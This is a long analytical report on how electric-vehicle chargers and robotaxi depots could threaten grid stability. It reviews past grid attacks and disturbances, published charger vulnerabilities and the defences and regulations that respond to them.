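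The amount of load that one command can reach is the least certain quantity and probably the most important, and every team assumes a figure for it. *BlackIoT* describes an attacker who takes over large numbers of household devices, while the attacker in the German study needs only two companies. If charging becomes concentrated in a few large fleets, the German scenario will be the more realistic one, and the milder results for evenly spread household devices will be less reassuring.

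Present evidence suggests that charging alone is unlikely to cause a national blackout on a large grid that follows the N-1 rule. Overloaded lines and local loss of supply are more plausible because much less load can cause them. It would be wrong to put a probability on either. Refat, Al-Mashdali and colleagues (2026), in *Voltage and Frequency Stability Analysis of Transmission Power Grids*, point out that even the ordinary effects of charging have received little study on transmission grids compared with local networks.

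Better data would narrow the dispute. Regulators would need to know how much load each company can switch and where, and which companies share a supplier, a login service or an update server. They would also need measurements of how different chargers respond to the same command and how many chargers are in use at once, because the German figure of 70 per cent is an assumption. Grid operators already know how long their lines can withstand an overload and how fast their staff can act. They could combine all this in a full model that includes local networks, and report the energy customers would lose instead of a success rate that each team defines differently.

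Soltan and colleagues recommended in 2018 that grid operators do this kind of analysis themselves, since outsiders have only public data. Operators could publish the conclusions and keep the details private, because a map of the loads that matter most could also help an attacker.

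## What real grid attacks and disturbances show

Real events involve things the simulations left out, such as control-room staff, local networks and badly configured equipment. None of the events below involved chargers, so each is at best a partial comparison. In Ukraine and Poland, intruders took over equipment belonging to utilities and power producers, whereas a load-altering attack works through customers' demand. Customers' demand has caused large disturbances in Virginia, but by accident. Voltage and frequency both tend to rise when demand drops suddenly and fall when it jumps, so the direction of a change also matters.

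### Ukraine, 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, intruders who had broken into three Ukrainian electricity distributors opened breakers at more than 50 substations. About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours, according to CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025). ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016) explains that the intruders operated the breakers remotely with legitimate credentials. The equipment therefore treated the commands as valid. The distributors had to switch to manual operation.

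A year later, malicious software cut off a transmission substation near Kyiv for about an hour. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university course notes, puts the loss at about 200 megawatts, a fifth of the city's consumption. *Anatomy of an attack* (2019) calls the direct effects "rather unimpressive" compared with what the software could have done.

The software also tried to disable protective relays. The attempt failed, but the security company Dragos argues that the blackout was only meant to prepare for it. Without its relay, a line or transformer may stay connected during a short circuit and suffer lasting damage. Relying on existing protections therefore assumes that intruders can't reach them, which is a safer assumption for a fuse than for a relay with a network connection.

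Both attacks support the argument that someone who can open a utility's breakers doesn't need chargers to cause a blackout, but they don't show whether coordinated charging could cause one.

### Poland, December 2025

The Polish attack is a closer comparison because most of its targets, like the sites in a charging network, were small and unstaffed, with similar equipment under remote control. On 29 December 2025, in snow and freezing weather, at least 30 wind and solar farms lost contact with local grid operators. The intruder had damaged their communication and remote-control equipment, but the farms kept generating.

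According to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, the official account from one of Poland's national cybersecurity teams, the intruder had enough access to put generation at risk too. Even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. Thirty depots of 4 megawatts each would total 120 megawatts, well under the 300-megawatt threshold at which Britain plans to regulate load controllers.

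The weaknesses were ordinary. Remote access to the sites required only a password, and much of the equipment still had its default password. CERT Polska also had information that companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords across sites, so an intruder who stole one password could potentially get into many sites. Many sites had divided their internal networks, but the intruder controlled the device that enforced the divisions. Some of the damaged controllers could check the signature on new firmware, but nobody had turned the check on, and a flaw could have let an intruder bypass it anyway.

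In two cases the intruder also disabled protective relays, the kind of equipment the Kyiv attack had failed to disable. Installers had left a default account active, against the manufacturer's recommendations. CERT Polska reports no resulting electrical damage, but other equipment would have had to protect against any short circuit at those points.

The intruder also attacked a combined heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers. Security software there recognised the data-destroying program and blocked it. This is evidence that securing software works, although someone had been inside the plant's network months earlier.

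At a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people, the attack stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system. Staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, and no customers lost heat or electricity. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that the plant at first blamed a contractor's mistake because maintenance was under way. Staff could begin repairs without knowing the cause, but the intruder was still in the network while they worked.

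The smaller plant shared a private mobile data network with other energy sites, and the network did not isolate them from each other. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes this configuration as common in Poland and, as far as the team knows, in other countries. It recommends blocking devices on such a network from contacting each other unless they need to, and trusting the network no more than the public internet. Charging operators that connect chargers over mobile data could check whether their own networks isolate the chargers from each other.

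American agencies concluded from the Polish incident that operators should change default passwords immediately and require their suppliers to do so in future, according to *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*.

The simulations had to assume how many sites one intruder can reach, and the attack in Poland provides some evidence on that number. It does not show that the intruder could have changed the output of all 30 farms at once, and it did not involve customers' demand.

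### Virginia, 2024 to 2026

On 10 July 2024, a surge protector failed on a high-voltage line in an area with many data centres. The line's automatic equipment tried several times to restore it, and each attempt caused another brief dip in voltage. Relays cleared every fault correctly in less than a tenth of a second, but about 1,500 megawatts of demand still disconnected from the grid.

NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* found that the data centres had switched themselves to backup power to protect their computers, and that the utility's equipment had disconnected none of this demand. Many of the data centres had equipment that counted voltage dips and, after several in quick succession, kept the site on backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. About 1,260 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid at the same moment and stayed off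 for hours.

The grid coped easily. Its frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and returned to normal in about four minutes. Voltage rose to 7 per cent above nominal, and staff switched off voltage-support equipment. But operators had not expected to lose so much demand, because they had traditionally planned for large losses of generation and had never seen a demand loss of this size after a fault. NERC advised them to obtain models of how large customers' equipment behaves and to study how much demand one fault could remove.

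The same thing happened again on a similar scale in February 2025. Then, on 22 July 2026, another line failure in northern Virginia cut demand by about 3,800 megawatts, the largest such loss in the history of PJM, the regional grid operator, and nearly 4 per cent of total demand in its region. The first group of data centres to disconnect reduced demand by 2,970 megawatts, which raised the voltage and caused a second group to disconnect. PJM reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes. NERC's standards allow 30.

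These losses are good evidence that existing protections work. The largest exceeded the 3,000-megawatt imbalance that continental Europe plans for, and it equalled the full output of about 950 average depots. But PJM is part of a very large grid, and the same loss would be far more serious on a smaller one such as Britain's.

The Virginia incident also shows that equipment at many sites can act together without an intruder or a shared command if the sites sense the same disturbance and have similar settings. Crypto mines have behaved in much the same way during ordinary faults, according to another NERC review (2026). A fleet's chargers could do the same if they are all one model.

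### Rules for large loads

NERC's first recommendations were voluntary. In May 2026 it issued its highest level of alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), which called on grid companies to take seven "essential actions". Companies had to answer 33 questions about these by August, but would face no penalty for failing to take the actions, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026).

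The federal energy regulator, FERC, wanted more certainty than voluntary timelines could give. On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest loss in Virginia, it ordered NERC to submit mandatory standards by the end of the year (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026).

NERC and PJM each filed proposals with FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). PJM's proposal would require sites to stay connected through brief voltage or frequency disturbances, which is known as ride-through. NERC's first standards were not due to include ride-through requirements, which PJM expected to follow in 2027. Texas already has a ride-through standard for data centres, and the first sites built to it are about to open (Cooper, 2026, *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*).

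| | NERC's proposed standards | PJM's proposed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Computational loads of 50 MW or more, connected at 100 kilovolts or more | Computational loads of 50 MW or more in PJM's region |
| Ride-through requirements | Expected in a later phase | Included |
| Timing | Filed in November 2026, awaiting FERC's decision | Proposed start on 16 January 2027, with at least a year for existing sites |

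*Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) gives the size and voltage limits for NERC's standards. PJM (2026) believes its rules would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centres had followed them. It plans to work next on how fast large sites may change their demand.

None of this would apply to a robotaxi depot. NERC's draft definition of a computational load covers servers, storage and networking equipment, but not chargers. Even without it, a 12-megawatt depot is far below the 50-megawatt threshold, and the Los Angeles depot takes its supply at 480 volts. The American thresholds also appear to apply to each site separately, while Britain plans to add up everything a company controls. A company with 50 depots of 4 megawatts each would control 200 megawatts, but none of its sites would reach the American threshold.

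PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu pointed out that wind and solar farms once had a similar problem, because their equipment disconnected during minor disturbances. PJM agreed on voluntary guidelines for them in 2019. American regulators have faced this problem with two kinds of equipment, each time after much of it was already connected, and chargers could become the third.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

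At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. According to Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 megawatts and took about 16 hours to restore supply, while Portugal lost 5,900 megawatts and took about 12 hours. The blackout was Europe's worst in more than 20 years and the first that began with voltage rising too high.

Voltage tends to rise when lines carry little power. Operators hold it down with power stations and devices called reactors, which absorb reactive power, the part of an alternating current that affects voltage without delivering energy. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes several weaknesses in this control:

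- Shortly after noon, staff damped swings of power across the grid. The measures worked, but they left lines carrying less power, which raised the voltage.
- Spain's wind and solar farms absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they did not respond when the voltage rose.
- Some conventional power stations did not provide the voltage control that the rules required.
- Staff had to connect reactors manually, and only about 58 per cent of reactor capacity was in use at 12:32.

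Spanish generators then began to disconnect. Three large losses, of 355, 727 and 928 megawatts, came within about 20 seconds. Each removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and caused more generators to disconnect. The frequency fell, and load shedding began in both countries. Load shedding could not stop the collapse, because disconnecting customers does not lower excess voltage and may raise it. The lines to France disconnected, and the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance.

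The official accounts differ in emphasis. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), blames generators that did not control voltage as the rules required, and denies that the grid had too little rotating mass. The Government of Spain (2025) concluded that the operator may also have scheduled too few power stations for voltage control. One scheduled station had withdrawn the evening before, and the operator did not replace it for the middle of the day. ENTSO-E's panel found no single cause and did not assign liability.

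The blackout was not a cyberattack. More than 75 people investigated this question for the Spanish government, and they found security weaknesses but no evidence that a cyberattack was the cause. ENTSO-E's board chair, Damian Cortinas, also said nothing in the panel's findings pointed to an attack, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*.

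Reserves and load shedding both look like weaker protections after this event. The first three large losses totalled 2,010 megawatts, well within the 3,000 for which continental operators hold reserves, yet the grid collapsed. Reserves correct frequency and can do little about voltage. Load shedding also operated in both countries but did not limit the collapse to a partial blackout. The simulations that ended in partial blackouts may therefore understate the risk to a grid whose voltage is already poorly controlled.

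That does not make a blackout caused by chargers likely. Spain's grid had been unstable since the morning, and several safeguards were missing or misused. The panel considers the remedies already technically feasible. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) counts 23 recommendations, 13 of them linked directly to the root causes, and notes that Spain has already acted on several. ENTSO-E wants better voltage control from generators, protection settings that suit the grid, and emergency schemes that can handle fast voltage changes.

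### Protection that acts in unison

The disturbances in Virginia and Spain also complicate the argument for physical limits. The data centres' protection worked as their owners intended, and some of the Spanish generators disconnected in line with the limits set to protect them. These protective responses disrupted the grid because so many happened at once.

Fuses and thermal cut-offs rarely trip at the same time, because each responds only to its own equipment, whereas devices that respond to voltage or frequency measure conditions they share with their neighbours. If every charger in a fleet has the same voltage limit, one disturbance can disconnect them all, even if the limit is built into hardware and no intruder can change it. Voltage- and frequency-sensing devices therefore need either varied settings or enough tolerance to stay connected through ordinary faults. Too much tolerance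 would defeat their purpose, so manufacturers and grid operators would have to agree on the settings.

### Demand that appears

None of these events began with a large block of customers switching on. The closest measured case is from Spain, where net demand on local networks rose by 317 megawatts early in the disturbance, according to Modern Power Systems. Small rooftop solar panels may have switched off, so that the houses drew power from the grid instead. One manufacturer of solar equipment reported that its small units had disconnected, but investigators could only estimate the total.

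The effect on the grid was similar to about 2,600 fast chargers starting at 120 kilowatts each. That total is slightly above Britain's planned threshold, which gives some support to the reasoning behind the threshold. But it was only one of many contributing factors, and nobody has shown that the grid would have survived without it.

Demand can also cause problems when it returns after a disturbance. The data centres in Virginia reconnected without trouble in 2024, but NERC warned that a large block reconnecting all at once could upset both frequency and voltage. It recommended that grid operators agree in advance with large customers on how quickly they may reconnect. A robotaxi fleet would need a similar agreement, because a power cut can strand its cars, as one in San Francisco did, and many of them may then need to charge at once.

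## How well charger software has withstood testing

The intruders in Ukraine and Poland got in with valid or default passwords and poorly protected remote access. Researchers have found similar weaknesses in chargers, though mostly in laboratories and at hacking contests.

The Sandia-led *Review of Electric Vehicle Charger Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities, Potential Impacts, and Defenses* summarises what testing had found by 2022. Sandia's staff had tested a dozen chargers and found that the circuit boards inside rarely encrypted the messages they exchanged, and that manufacturers often left debugging ports open. Idaho National Laboratory had examined six slow chargers, two of them prototypes, between 2014 and 2017. All six ran outdated operating systems and unsigned firmware. Other devices on the same mobile provider's network could reach them, though devices on the public internet could not.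 CERT Polska criticised much the same arrangement at Polish energy sites years later.

Some cases in the review involved many chargers at once. The Idaho team took over a manufacturer's update server, which then sent altered firmware to all of that manufacturer's chargers. Another company, Growatt, had 2.9 million devices on a network that barely checked who was sending commands, so an outsider could have stopped its chargers from working. The one real attack came early in Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when chargers along the motorway between Moscow and Saint Petersburg stopped working and displayed anti-Putin messages. A Ukrainian company that supplied some of their components had reportedly kept remote access to them.

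Even so, Sandia's reviewers were fairly optimistic, because established defences from other kinds of computing would also work for chargers. Later tests give some idea of how far manufacturers have adopted them.

### Pwn2Own Automotive

The Zero Day Initiative, part of the security company Trend Micro, has run an annual contest called Pwn2Own Automotive since 2024. Contestants win prizes for breaking into chargers, cars' infotainment units and other products through previously unknown flaws. The initiative reports the flaws to the manufacturers and publishes them later.

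*Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that contestants found 76 previously unknown flaws across all categories in January 2026 and won $1,047,000. *EVSE Cybersecurity Landscape* (Fulgencio) puts the charger share at 53 per cent, or about 40 flaws.

| Contest | Flaws in all categories | Flaws in chargers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 49 | 29 |
| 2025 | 49 | about 25 |
| 2026 | 76 | about 40 |

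Some of these figures are inferred. *Tap to Pwn* (Elia, 2026) counts 174 flaws over the three contests, and *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026 Day 2* (VicOne, 2026) gives 49 as the record before 2026, so the first two contests must have produced 49 each. The charger figure for 2024 comes from *From Pwn2Own Automotive* (Li, 2025). The 2025 figure is Elia's total for chargers minus the figures for the other two years. That total is 96 in one chart and 92 in another, but either way chargers account for a little over half of all the flaws.

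AutoConnectedCar's *Hackers Win Over $1Million Found Vulnerabilites in EV Chargers* (2026) notes that the contest drew a record number of entries, so the jump in 2026 doesn't show that chargers became less secure. The success rate is more informative. In the daily results that Childs published, 30 of 35 attempts on chargers succeeded. Contestants broke into five of the six charger products they tried, and ran out of time in the only attempt on the sixth, made by Emporia.

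Half of the successful entries relied at least partly on a flaw that another contestant had already used or that was already known. A flaw that several teams find independently can't be very well hidden. The overlap also means manufacturers might have stopped many of these entries by fixing a fairly small number of mistakes.

In several entries, contestants also altered the signal that the charger sends to the vehicle, which means they had reached the part of the software that affects charging. Whether that could damage a battery also depends on other protections.

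Most of the products were home chargers. Elia attributes 88 of the 174 flaws to slower chargers and only four to fast ones. In 2026 four entries succeeded against an Alpitronic fast charger, and SecurityWeek (2026) reports that the organiser called one of them "the first public exploit of a supercharger". The count for fast chargers is probably low because few contestants had tried them. Robotaxi depots rely on fast chargers, so the contests provide less evidence about the equipment most important to a fleet than about home chargers.

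Contests are also a poor guide to how common flaws are. Contestants pick targets they expect to break, and a successful entry doesn't show how many chargers in use have the same flaw. Trend Micro and VicOne, which co-hosted the 2026 event, both sell security products and benefit from the attention. But laboratories that choose chargers in other ways find similar problems. The Dutch laboratory ElaadNL, for example, tests public and private chargers supplied to it. Its *Test report Cyber security issues AC and DC charging stations* lists internal services exposed over the charging cable, outdated network services and accessible internal ports among its common findings.

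### Flaws in individual chargers

Authentication can be weak because a device doesn't protect the secrets it uses to check identities. According to Zero Day Initiative (2026), ChargePoint had left a secret value in the software of its Home Flex charger, and an intruder could have used it to recover stored passwords and break in further. ChargePoint fixed the flaw with new firmware. Manufacturers can avoid this mistake by giving each charger its own random secrets, but it is still common. At the 2026 contest, one team broke into a Grizzl-E charger with the help of a password built into its software.

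An unsafe update process can let someone install firmware that the charger should refuse. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Tesla Wall Connector Firmware Downgrade Vulnerability* (2025) describes a home charger that accepted old versions of its firmware. Someone with physical access could restore a flaw that Tesla had already fixed, then run their own code on the charger. A signature check alone can't prevent this, because the manufacturer's old firmware still has a valid signature. Tesla added a check that rejects older versions, but Synacktiv, the security company that had found the downgrade flaw, later bypassed it, as described in *Exploiting the Tesla Wall Connector from its charge port connector*.

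A memory error occurs when a program reads or writes outside the space set aside for some data. In the worst case, it lets an intruder run their own instructions. The Home Flex had such an error in the code that handles messages from its operator. According to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) ChargePoint Home Flex OCPP getpreq Stack-based Buffer Overflow Remote Code Execution* (2026), someone on a neighbouring part of the network could have taken full control of the charger without a password. ChargePoint fixed this in the same firmware release. Writing charger software in languages that prevent most memory errors would remove much of the problem.

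Manufacturers leave some maintenance ports exposed for repairs and debugging. On Autel's MaxiCharger home model, anyone who could reach the USB port could access some functions without authentication, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Autel MaxiCharger AC Elite Home USB Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026). Autel fixed the flaw with new firmware, so the port could stay in use for maintenance.

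Several of these flaws require physical access, which makes them much less dangerous to a grid, because an attacker would have to visit thousands of chargers to move a large load. Access to one charger can still let an attacker reach other systems if the charger stores passwords that other chargers share, or if the operator's network gives it too much access. Some flaws require no visit. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Autel MaxiCharger AC Elite Home WebSockets Integer Underflow Remote Code Execution* (2026) describes a memory error in the same Autel model that an intruder could have used remotely without logging in. Autel has fixed that one too.

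### Operator platforms

Sayed and Sarieddine (2026), in *Vulnerability Research Update*, report tests of 16 operators' live central systems. All 16 had the same six weaknesses. The most important was that the systems did not properly verify the identity of chargers connecting to them.

An impostor could take a real charger's place and receive the operator's commands meant for it. It could also send false data, obtain copies of firmware or overload the system with messages. This is less serious than the Growatt case, because impersonating one charger does not by itself give control of the others. But false reports may lead an operator, or a scheduling agent that relies on them, to make bad decisions about the rest of the network.

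Sayed and Sarieddine recommend well-known remedies: certificates that let the charger and the central system verify each other, a rule that closes duplicate connections that use the same charger's identity, and limits on how often a device may connect or send messages. Newer versions of OCPP support certificates, but Sheppard, Wadhams and colleagues (2025), in *Wicked Problem, Parsimonious Solution*, note that version 1.6 is still more common in public chargers.

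The researchers published the original study in 2024. Between January and March 2026, the American cybersecurity agency CISA issued 12 advisories covering 47 flaws at 12 companies. Sayed and Sarieddine do not say which of those companies have applied the remedies.

### A modem used across brands

Fast chargers and vehicles exchange messages over the charging cable through a modem. In *PIBuster*, Szakály, Köhler and Martinovic (2025) of the University of Oxford collected modem settings from 69 charging stations and compared them with results from a laboratory test rig. They found that 41 of the stations (59 per cent) had a configuration that would let an outsider overwrite the modem's settings.

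The worst consequence the team identified was a failure that could be fixed only by replacing hardware. At a depot, this might put chargers out of service until new parts arrived. Cars would go uncharged, but an intruder could not use the failure to switch load on and off repeatedly.

The survey is better evidence of how common a flaw is than any contest result, because it also counted the chargers that were configured safely, but its sample is small. A depot that bought all its chargers from one manufacturer might have the bad configuration in every one of them or in none, so the risk to a fleet could be higher or lower than the average.

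The flaw affected several brands because their chargers used modem chips from the same Qualcomm family. All the fast chargers that the Oxford team tested had these chips, and many ran firmware dating back to 2013, according to VicOne's *Understanding the Vulnerabilities in EV Charging Communication*. The Southwest Research Institute's *Uncovering Security Flaws in DC Chargers for Electric Vehicles* (2025) reported a similar weakness. MITRE's *Exposure of Sensitive Information Through Metadata in Powerline Communication Firmware* (2025), the official record of the Oxford flaw, listed no known exploitation when it appeared that August.

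Qualcomm's fix stopped manufacturers from choosing whether to protect the modem, a choice they had been getting wrong. Qualcomm's *QCA7005* states that new firmware blocks remote devices from reading or changing the modem's information, and that nobody can turn this protection off. The modem still had problems after this fix. Qualcomm's security bulletin for May 2026 lists a critical memory error in it, according to ZeroPath's *Quick Look*, and a record published in June describes another flaw that exposes its configuration (Lutra Security's *Exposure of Sensitive Information Through Metadata in Powerline Communication Firmware* (2026)).

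Old shared code can cause the same problem as a shared chip. The security company PlaxidityX found a memory error in an open-source program for charging communication. The program had apparently not changed since 2013, and charging stations still commonly use it. Qualcomm fixed the error in its internal tool, but that does not repair the copies that manufacturers built into their products years ago.

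### A worm that crossed brands

At the Black Hat conference in the United States in August 2026, two researchers from the security company Fuzzware.io demonstrated a worm, or self-spreading program, that exploited a chain of flaws in different products. It started in a Tesla home charger, moved to an Alpine infotainment unit and then took control of chargers made by Autel and ChargePoint. After the first cable connection, it spread without human help (iTnews' *Researchers chain Tesla charger bug into a four-vendor EV worm* (2026)).

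Tesla confirmed the flaw in its charger and said it had patched the flaw in late 2025 and sent the update to its chargers. The researchers used contest equipment, and one of them, Tobias Scharnowski, said they had not shown an attack spreading across arbitrary vehicles or chargers, or "anything approaching grid destabilisation".

The demonstration weakens one argument for relying on existing electrical protections, which is that differences among chargers limit how many will misbehave together. Variety still makes a worm harder to build, because the researchers needed a flaw in each product along the way, but it did not stop this one. Dividing an operator's central system into segments might not contain such a worm either, because the worm can pass directly between nearby devices.

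The number of chargers a similar worm could reach in practice is unknown. It would depend on how many still had the flaws and how often vulnerable devices came close to each other. The worm might spread more easily in a depot where the same cars move between the same chargers every day, but nobody has tested that.

### Why the same flaws return

Most of the flaws in this record are familiar to security engineers, and published standards already address them. The flaws Li examined in a Phoenix Contact charging controller from the first Pwn2Own Automotive contest included unauthenticated firmware updates, unprotected management services and programs with more privileges than they needed.

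For each flaw, Li found at least one relevant control in NIST IR 8473, the American guidance on fast charging, and in IEC 62443, a general standard for industrial control systems. ISO 15118 covered almost none of the flaws, because it protects only the communication between the vehicle and the charger. A charger can therefore comply with ISO 15118 and still have an unprotected maintenance service.

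Li blames voluntary adoption. Self-assessment is another weakness, because a company that checks its controls one by one can miss an attack that combines several small flaws. Li thinks finding such combinations requires testers who try to break in. Britain's planned rules for load controllers include yearly self-assessment and outside audits, so the rules' value will depend partly on whether the audits include such testing.

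The comparison supports a narrower conclusion than the one in VicOne's sales material, where Elia presents the contest results as proof that compliance is not security. Li studied one product, and the controls are broad. A general instruction to restrict access will match almost any authentication flaw, so a match does not show that a company following the guidance would have found that flaw.

Still, the same manufacturers have repeated the same kinds of mistake. At the 2026 contest, all seven attempts on a related Phoenix Contact controller succeeded. The controller still did not properly check firmware before installing it, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Phoenix Contact CHARX SEC-3150 Missing Cryptographic Signature Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026). Kaspersky Lab reported a memory error in ChargePoint's charging equipment in 2018, seven years before other researchers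 reported the one in the Home Flex. Contestants broke into ChargePoint and Autel chargers in 2026, a year after *Pwn2Own Automotive 2025* (Childs, 2025) recorded successful attacks on both brands.

*Cybersecurity in Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists physical tampering, insecure updates, weaknesses in the communication standards and badly configured cloud systems, much as Sandia's reviewers did in 2022. This is weaker evidence that the problems recur than the contest results are, because a review of existing research partly repeats older findings. Sheppard and colleagues attribute the problem to a "build-and-forget" habit, in which manufacturers sell a charger and leave its buyer to deal with the software. They propose scoring the quality and security of all the software in a charger throughout its development, but have no results from chargers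 yet.

### Patching and disclosure

AutoConnectedCar reports that the Zero Day Initiative normally gives manufacturers 90 days to prepare a fix before it publishes technical details. It has often waited longer. It published Autel's USB flaw 118 days after reporting it, Tesla's update flaw after 137 days and ChargePoint's exposed secret after 368 days. Each manufacturer had a fix by the time of publication.

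Phoenix Contact's missing firmware check was an exception. The advisory appeared on 30 July 2026, with a fix due by 12 August, so the flaw may have been public for up to two weeks before a repair was available. The practical risk was probably modest, because the advisory gave few details and an intruder would have needed other flaws too.

A long delay gives others time to find the flaw. The number of duplicate finds at the contest suggests this is a realistic concern, although Elia reports no evident state campaigns against charging. Operators also get protection at different times. Trend Micro advertises in *Discovering critical vulnerabilities across connected vehicles, EV chargers, and automotive systems* that its customers are protected an average of 71 days before the rest of the industry.

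A published fix can take years to reach chargers. Tesla makes its own chargers and can update them directly, but a fix for a Qualcomm modem has to pass through each charger manufacturer and often an operator as well. Some modems still run firmware from 2013. A fleet that uses one model of charger would at least need to test each fix only once.

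## Whether chargers and depots stay safe when software or equipment fails

Fixes reach chargers slowly, so some will run flawed software for years. The harm a bug or an intruder can do in that time depends on which protections still work after the software fails. Jonathan Andersson and Thanos Kaliyanakis, two researchers at the Zero Day Initiative, tested this by making home chargers deliver more current than their manufacturers designed them to. They presented the results at the Black Hat USA security conference in 2025.

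### Home chargers beyond their rated current

Lin's *Electric Vehicle Charger Security Risks* describes tests for the security company VicOne in which researchers set each charger to 80 amperes, the most that this type of charger can offer a car. The chargers were rated for only 40 or 48 amperes, but all of them delivered 80. The charging cables got as hot as 177 °C, and several melted and caught fire.

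One charger overheated while reporting a much lower current than it was delivering. Staff monitoring it remotely would have had no reason to shut it off. The console of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, similarly misled its operator by showing too low a dose.

Accounts differ on how many chargers the researchers tested. The Black Hat conference abstract *Peril at the Plug* (2025) gives seven. Lin gives eight but names only seven, made by Autel, ChargePoint, Wolfbox, Ubiquiti, Enel X Way, Tesla and Emporia. The researchers may have added one after writing the abstract.

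The two accounts also differ on how many chargers had protection that worked without software. According to Lin, none had a hardware circuit to stop excess current. Conference Intel's *Peril at the Plug* (2025), from a site that publishes AI reviews of conference talks, reports that "most" of the chargers lacked independent safety mechanisms, but doesn't identify any that had them. Lin's account is more detailed and probably more reliable. Either way, such protection was rare among the chargers, which included several well-known brands.

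### Why the household breaker reacts slowly

The cables could burn even though a house has a breaker on the charger's circuit, because installers choose the breaker to suit the wiring in the wall. The American electrical code allows a continuous load, such as a charger, to use only 80 per cent of a circuit's rating, so a 48-ampere charger normally has a 60-ampere breaker.

| | 40 A charger | 48 A charger |
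|---|---|---|
| Current in the test | 80 A | 80 A |
| Heat in the charging cable, compared with full rated load | 4 times | 2.8 times |
| Usual breaker | 50 A | 60 A |
| Overload on the breaker | 60% | 33% |

Breakers react slowly to small overloads. Lin estimates that a 60-ampere breaker would take an hour to trip at 80 amperes, and the charging cable could ignite before then. That cable, which connects the charger to the car, has a lower rating than the breaker. The main breaker in the earlier depot example worked because its rating matched that of the cables it protected.

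All the chargers complied with national and international standards, according to Lin. Compliance therefore did not guarantee that a charger would stay safe after its own controls failed.

The researchers want manufacturers to add a hardware circuit that keeps the current within the charger's rating, whatever its software does. Lin agrees and describes such circuits as almost always inexpensive. Lin also advises owners to take several precautions:

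- disconnect the charger from all networks
- use a short cable and never leave it coiled, because a coil traps heat
- consider a charger rated for the full 80 amperes, on a 100-ampere breaker

Buying an 80-ampere charger follows Lampe and Gold's principle that equipment should be able to withstand the worst command its software can send. Disconnecting the charger from the network suits a household better than a fleet, because a fleet operator needs the connection to schedule and monitor charging.

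The tests deliberately assumed a worst case, which the abstract describes as an intruder bypassing the safety mechanisms to cause as much damage as possible. The researchers did not estimate how likely that is. The danger also depends on how much current the car accepts. Lin says many modern cars accept 80 amperes, but a car whose built-in converter can take only 48 would draw no more than that. The tests did not cover fast chargers, which have different protections, so they provide little evidence about the chargers in a robotaxi depot.

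### Faults that a supply breaker cannot stop

Idaho National Laboratory (2025) analysed vehicles and chargers as one electrical system and identified two sources of dangerous fault current besides the grid. Capacitors in the equipment can suddenly release their stored charge into a fault, and the vehicle's battery can feed a short circuit. Both can lead to thermal runaway and fire.

A breaker at the depot can cut off the grid supply, but it cannot stop a vehicle's battery from feeding a short circuit on the vehicle's side. A fuse or contactor between the battery and the fault has to do that. The depot's owner can choose the breakers but depends on the vehicle's manufacturer for the fuse or contactor.

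The laboratory cites cases from South Korea, Germany and California in which faults began in charging systems. It also consulted vehicle manufacturers, charging operators and maintenance companies, who wanted standard fault codes and better diagnostic tools. Depots with several brands of charger would benefit most from standard codes, because staff could recognise the same fault in any of them.

### Vehicles that relied on a reported measurement

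A vehicle's contactors provide protection only if they close under the right conditions. *HotWire* (Chen, Shahriar, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined how four production cars decide when to connect their batteries to a fast charger. In three, the battery-management computer relied on the charger's false report of the electrical conditions and connected the battery. The fourth checked the report against its own voltage sensor and did not connect.

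As a result, the three cars' batteries slowly lost charge, and the drivers got no warning. The loss was small, an estimated 2 per cent of one battery's capacity in an hour, and no battery was damaged. Exploiting the weakness requires a physical connection to each car, so it cannot affect thousands of cars at once, as a command from a charging operator can. For a fleet, the likely harm is a car without enough charge to work.

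*HotWire* tested four cars, chosen for their different battery-management systems. That is too few to show how common the weakness is, and the paper does not present its result as an estimate. *DrainDead* (Löw, Bayerl and colleagues, 2025) had separately discharged cars from various manufacturers. *HotWire* reports that this work found the same weakness in a European group of cars, and that the two studies' results agreed for the one model both tested.

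The weakness arose partly because DIN 70121, the older standard behind most fast charging, is ambiguous. It calls for the charger and battery voltages to match before the two connect, but does not clearly require the vehicle to confirm this with its own measurement. A manufacturer could therefore leave out the check and still comply.

#### The manufacturers' fixes

The vulnerable cars already had suitable voltage sensors, but their software did not check them at this step. A firmware update can make the car compare the charger's report with its own measurement and stay disconnected if they disagree. Two of the four manufacturers committed to sending such an update over the air within 6 to 12 months. However, according to the abstract in USENIX's *WOOT '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), the research has already prompted firmware updates and stronger authentication at several vendors.

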